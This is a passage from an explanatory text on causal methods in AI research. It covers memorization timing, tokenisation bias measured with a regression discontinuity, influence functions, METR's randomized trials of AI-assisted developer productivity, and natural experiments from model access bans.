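Lesci and colleagues scored 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones with 96 copies of a model saved during training. By the estimates above, this takes about 0.4% of the computing used to train the model once. Larger models memorized more and forgot less, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorization. Passages had the strongest immediate effect early in training. But by the end of the first pass through the data, memorization was strongest for the most recent passages, and many earlier ones no longer had a detectable effect.

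Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers put text the model should learn from but not memorize in the early part of training. Pythia's own developers had found that a passage's position made no difference, and Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistics. They sampled only 100 passages from each 1,000 steps, so an effect they could not detect may still exist but be small. The estimates are averages over these groups of passages, so the publisher cannot use them to determine what the model has memorized from any one article.

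### The cut-off in a model's vocabulary

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used a regression discontinuity to find out how a model's vocabulary affects its predictions. Developers often build a vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The model reads "hello" as one token if the word is in the vocabulary, but otherwise may read it as "he" and "llo". A perfect model would give the word the same probability either way.

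Lesci and colleagues compared pieces just inside the vocabulary with pieces just outside it. Comparing all the pieces inside with all those outside would be misleading, because the most frequent pieces are added first. To find out which pieces would have come next, they let the program run past its limit of 32,000. They assume that without the cut-off, a piece's probability would change smoothly with its rank. Wealthier parents in Chile could choose schools just past a class-size threshold, but nothing comparable sorts pieces of words around the cut-off.

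In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for pieces in the vocabulary and −10.60 for those left out. The difference of 2.88 means that including a piece in the vocabulary made the same characters nearly 18 times as probable (e<sup>2.88</sup>). In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 pieces around the cut-off, but settled with at least 1,000 on each side. One could also check for jumps at ranks where nothing changes, such as 30,000. The design would fail if the developer had picked the vocabulary size to include particular words. The result may not apply to much more common pieces, since the effect was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000.

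The method doesn't need a second model for comparison, but Lesci and colleagues still had to train their own models to study, because few developers publish the list of candidate tokens that just missed the vocabulary.

### Randomizing what a model learns from

A researcher who controls the training data can also run a randomized experiment. She could write 1,000 invented facts, insert a random 500 into the data, and later ask the model about all 1,000. Its answers about the facts she left out would show how often it guesses correctly.

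*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) puts ten experiments into one training run, including experiments on how models acquire knowledge and on watermarks in their training data. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the shared run takes a tenth of the 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations that ten separate runs would take. Text inserted for one experiment could change the result of another, much as training thousands of bookkeepers changes the pay of existing bookkeepers. The paper includes a way to test for such interference before the main run, and concludes that its ten experiments were independent enough.

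Treatments can share a training run only if each has its own outcome. If a researcher wants to know whether adding computer code to the training data makes a model better at logic, one run gives her a treated model and nothing to compare it with. She has to train several models with the code and several without it, because models trained from different seeds would differ even if their data were the same.

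Influence functions estimate what removing a training example x would have done, without training again:

weights without x ≈ weights + (1/N) × H<sup>−1</sup> × gradient for x

Here N is the number of training examples, the gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights makes the model predict x worse, and H describes the curvature of the loss. Like attribution patching, the method extrapolates from a gradient. It assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Lesci and colleagues note that language models typically meet none of the method's conditions, so its estimates can be badly biased. Checking an influence estimate takes a whole training run, whereas checking an attribution patching score takes one rerun of the model.

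### A trial with experienced programmers

A programmer who has fixed a bug with AI can't forget the solution and fix it again without AI. METR, the organization that measures what AI systems can do, therefore randomized tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then allowed AI on a random half or so of the tasks, and the developers mostly used it through the code editor Cursor. The outcome was

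change = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers listed their tasks before the draw, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more pieces. The trial measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, since the developers could choose not to use it. The result applies to people who already knew their code well. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may help in other settings and that later models might help in this one.

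METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that its data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to work without AI. METR (2026) still published the raw estimates, in which a negative number means that AI saved time:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
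|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose AI cuts a four-hour task to one hour and makes no difference to a two-hour task. If developers submit equal numbers of both, AI halves their total time. If they withhold the four-hour tasks, the trial finds no effect. Assignment is still random, but the trial estimates the effect of AI only on tasks that developers are willing to do without it.

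Some developers also did not finish tasks after learning they could not use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a worse problem because, if developers give up on the longest tasks when they have to work without AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

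Surveys cost less than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Each had to guess how their work would have gone without AI, which is the outcome Holland said nobody can observe. The developers in the 2025 trial had guessed wrong by about 40 percentage points, and METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave lower estimates than any other group. Surveys measure what people believe about AI, so they are a poor substitute for trials in measuring how much time it saves.

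METR then tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5, the newer model, took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because the task is fixed, participants can't withhold the tasks AI is best at. But the pilot covers only one task and doesn't compare either model with working unaided.

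### When a model disappears for 19 days

Governments sometimes create the kind of variation that METR has to pay for. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 began, an American export control directive cut off access to the model, and access did not return until July. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used only Opus 4.8. It measures the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that developers merged into the project within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

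Having access to a model isn't the same as using it. The first group named Fable 5 in 82% of its pull requests before the suspension, 1% during it and 27% afterwards. The Wald ratio therefore gives a rough effect of

1.4 / ((0.82 + 0.27) / 2 − 0.01) = 2.6

percentage points for each pull request that used the model. Hua estimates 2.7, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

Hua tested the parallel trends assumption by comparing the suspension with the weeks before the release, when nobody had Fable 5 either. If the assumption held, the estimate should have been zero, but it was −2.6 points. Chance could explain that, since the interval included zero, but the two groups may have diverged by more than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

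The outcome measure, the share of pull requests merged, is a bigger problem. The Fable 5 users already had 93% of their pull requests merged before the release, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, usually without anyone else's approval. The study is good evidence against a large rise in the merge rate, but that is a narrower finding than its title implies. A better model could help a developer write a larger or more useful change without affecting whether she merges it.

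Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 created an earlier natural experiment, which compared having a chatbot with not having one. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. It found that the ban temporarily increased the output of less experienced developers and reduced experienced developers' productivity on routine tasks.

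Some Italians probably got round the ban with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, since searches for "VPN" rose during the ban. If a quarter of ChatGPT's Italian users kept access this way, the comparison would show only three quarters of the effect of losing ChatGPT. Suddenly losing a tool may also do more damage than never having had it, because people need time to go back to their old methods.

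These comparisons of individual developers can miss effects on their colleagues. If AI helps one programmer write more code, someone else may have to spend longer reviewing it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, therefore compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt, so the comparison would be biased if they tended to adopt just as they started larger projects, which would have lengthened reviews anyway.
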